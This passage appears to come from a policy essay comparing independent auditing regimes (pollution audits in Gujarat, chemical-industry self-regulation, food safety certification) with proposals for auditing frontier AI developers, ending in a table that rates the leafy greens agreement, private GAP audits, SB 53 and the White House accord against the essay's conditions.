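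Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit those factories' influence.

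Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so those probably helped. The changes may also depend on one another. A factory could still secretly pay an auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecking would do less good if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

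Supermarkets could copy most of this system by having growers pay into a common fund, assigning the auditors, and sending a second inspector to one farm in five. This would cost more, because the fee in Gujarat was almost twice what factories had been paying. Packing houses are also harder to recheck than smokestacks, since a floor that was dry on the day of the audit may be wet ten days later.

### A chemical industry program without penalties

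The factories in Gujarat had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment.

The American chemical industry tried to improve its conduct without such penalties. Its reputation had suffered badly in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves every year. A board member called the approach a "velvet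 glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies using emissions reports from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and type of product. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began. Afterward they improved no faster than nonmembers, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly.

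There are two likely reasons. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like its more careful competitors. Once it joins, it has less reason to spend money cleaning up, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so.

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made a company cleaner, but their study doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, and the program may have put pressure on nonmembers as well.

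They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or independent certifiers. The industry later moved in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that effective programs discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

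Like the original Responsible Care, the White House accord lets companies write their own standards and has no penalties, though it calls for outside auditors.

### Public standards and the best available advice

Critics can find the gaps in a standard only if they can read it. The Pew Charitable Trusts could compare the leafy greens rules with other produce standards, but outsiders can't do the same with the unpublished federal AI testing framework.

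When the text of a standard is public, people can also see what auditors haven't checked. Auditing companies had inspected garment suppliers in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed in 2013, but their contracts covered working conditions, not the strength of the building (Verbruggen, 2022, *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*). A clothing brand that knew only that its supplier had passed might have assumed that somebody had checked the building's structure.

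Even an independent inspector won't help much if they look for the wrong things. Restaurants don't hire their government inspectors, yet a study of more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest. The inspections may have made all the restaurants safer, but diners couldn't use the scores to decide which ones to avoid. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) cites this study and another on American railroads, where high audit scores did not necessarily go with better safety.

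Powell and colleagues also describe a Peanut Corporation of America plant that received a "superior" audit rating in March 2008. The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts were susceptible to Salmonella. The company's own tests had found Salmonella in its products the previous June. An outbreak linked to the company made 691 people ill and killed nine.

Good results on a narrow test can mislead people too. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, report that the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised 100 percent accuracy across demographic groups, citing a testing method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The test did not cover how the company had obtained people's photographs, which was the subject of several legal actions.

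To stop auditors from grading AI developers only against each other, someone outside the companies would have to say which tests and safeguards are the best available. NIST could do part of this. When experts disagree, as they did about chlorine in wash water that a packing house uses only once, an auditor could ask the firm to justify its choice in writing and deduct points if it can't.

### Revision after an incident

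The Global Food Safety Initiative, which benchmarks food audit schemes, tightened its requirements after outbreaks at audited companies. According to Verbruggen, it now has stricter rules on auditors' competence, unannounced visits and fraud. Food regulators in several countries, including the United States, have started to treat a certificate from a recognized scheme as a sign of lower risk, and typically inspect certified companies less often or less thoroughly. An outdated private standard can therefore weaken public inspection too.

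Revision can also make a standard weaker. SB 53 lets a developer drop a promise and wait up to 30 days to explain why. The California leafy greens board has sought comment on proposed water rules before adopting them. Comment periods like this give opponents a chance to stop a change and let the public see who asked for it.

### Lawsuits against careless auditors

The threat of a lawsuit could make auditors more careful, but much depends on what their contracts say. Verbruggen describes an English case, *Perrett v. Collins*, in which an inspector approved a home-built aircraft that had the wrong gearbox. The court held that the inspector owed a duty of care to a passenger injured on the test flight, because the plane couldn't have taken off without the approval.

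Victims of the Rana Plaza collapse had less success suing the auditing company Bureau Veritas. Canadian courts dismissed their claim mainly because it came too late. The courts also found that the company owed the workers no duty over the building's structure, which nobody had hired it to examine.

Auditors can limit their liability with narrow contracts, and they typically require clients to cover any liability from the clients' own safety violations. A standard could close part of this gap in liability by setting the minimum that every audit must include.

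Liability might also drive auditors out of business. The Oklahoma judge who dismissed a claim over the Jensen Farms audit wrote that a duty to consumers would place an "unreasonable burden" on auditors, according to Natural Products Insider. English courts have mostly rejected this kind of argument in cases of physical injury, but they were deciding what was fair to the victim, so their rulings don't show whether auditors would stay in the market.

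The worry is more serious in AI, where one catastrophe could cost far more than any auditor or insurer could pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. A careless auditor would still face lawsuits. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it can't work until someone has established the best practices.

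### What small firms can afford

Better audits usually cost more, and a company comparing quotes often picks the cheapest, which probably buys the least auditor time. If small firms can't afford a proper audit, the standard will protect their larger competitors as well as the public. Verbruggen writes that the cost of overlapping food schemes is said to be a barrier, especially for small suppliers in developing countries.

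The leafy greens agreement charges handlers by the carton, so a small company pays less toward the inspections than a large one. This is better than giving small firms an easier safety test, at least where their products are just as dangerous. An AI startup with few customers could still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 bases its heaviest duties partly on revenue, which measures what a developer can afford and may be only weakly related to how dangerous its models are.

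### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell the public how much an AI audit establishes. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

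Suppose a company says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. At the first level, an auditor might test the model the company provides. At the second, the auditor might also read internal test results and interview the engineers. To reach the fourth, the auditor would need to be sure that the company hadn't hidden bad results or supplied a safer model than the one it uses.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the peak of current practice and recommended it for all frontier developers. They set the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and considered the top two not yet feasible. Anthropic may have moved toward the second level in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to that of its employees.

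The proposal addresses several weaknesses in food audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties with developers and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards.

That body is modeled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. But those companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of Brundage's colleagues on the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more business if developers adopted the proposal.

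They also address the objection that a fixed standard would soon be out of date. An audit report would list the assumptions behind its findings, and a finding would expire when one of its assumptions stopped being true. If an auditor had approved a developer's safeguards for a model that couldn't browse the internet, the approval would lapse when the developer gave the model a browser. Auditors would check slow-changing things such as management at regular intervals, and would return after a major release or a serious incident.

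### Checking whether developers keep their promises

A more modest proposal is to have outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. Anthropic and G42, another AI developer, had already committed to compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

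Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of the review. In the minimalist one, a large accounting firm looks at organization charts and public documents, at no fixed interval. The company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to reveal the result or delay anything if the reviewer finds a violation. The public would learn very little from such a review.

In the comprehensive version, the accounting firm and technical experts conduct a review every 12 months and can examine code and monitoring systems. The reviewers first turn the framework into a list of specific checks. If a developer has promised outside testing before every release, they might look for a test report dated before each launch. The developer publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. For a developer covered by SB 53, the review could also uncover violations that the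 attorney general would otherwise hear about only from a whistleblower.

Reviewers may leak secrets, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may also be less candid when they know an outsider will read what they write. Some costs are the same however limited the review is, so even the minimalist version may be too expensive for small developers.

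### Whether independence costs access and expertise

A developer might show less to an auditor it didn't choose. It has legitimate reasons to be careful, since a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile government. But when Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields including finance, health care and transportation, every one had some way to get auditors confidential information. AI developers could have auditors read sensitive documents in a secure room and keep a log of every file they open.

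Expertise is harder to secure, because few people outside the developers know how to test the most capable models. The Gujarat experiment is somewhat encouraging, since the same auditing firms became more honest when someone other than the companies they audited assigned and paid them. An independent body could likewise assign METR, Apollo Research and similar groups to developers, and pay them from a fund that all the developers contributed to. A developer could then no longer drop an evaluator for writing a critical report. With so few groups to choose from, though, the body might struggle to find one that hadn't recently worked for the same developer.

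### The conditions applied to produce and AI

The leafy greens agreement meets more of the seven conditions than any of the other three arrangements in the table, but it didn't prevent the fall 2018 outbreak from California romaine. A standard can therefore do fairly well on these conditions and still fail.

The White House accord has no penalties, and SB 53's penalties don't make up for that. A company covered by both would face a California penalty for a bad audit only if the auditor's findings showed that it had also broken the state law or its own framework. Much about the accord is unknown because the companies' internal standards aren't due yet.

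| Condition | Leafy greens agreement | Private GAP audits | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Mostly: state inspectors, funded by an industry charge | Weak: the farm often chooses and pays | No outside audit required | Weak: each company hires its own; who pays is unknown |
| Penalties | Loss of certification, rarely used | Lost sales, unevenly enforced | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
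| Public text | Yes | Varies by scheme | Yes, including developers' frameworks | Accord: yes. Company standards: unknown |
| Best available advice | Partly: outside scientists review limits, but some evidence is weak | Varies by scheme | Each developer decides | Unknown |
| Revision after incidents | Yes, sometimes slowly | In some schemes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Auditor liability | Unknown | Unsettled: American judges disagree | Unknown | Unknown |
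| Affordable entry | Charge depends on volume; growers' costs unknown | Often poor for small farms | Heaviest duties fall only on large developers | Unknown |
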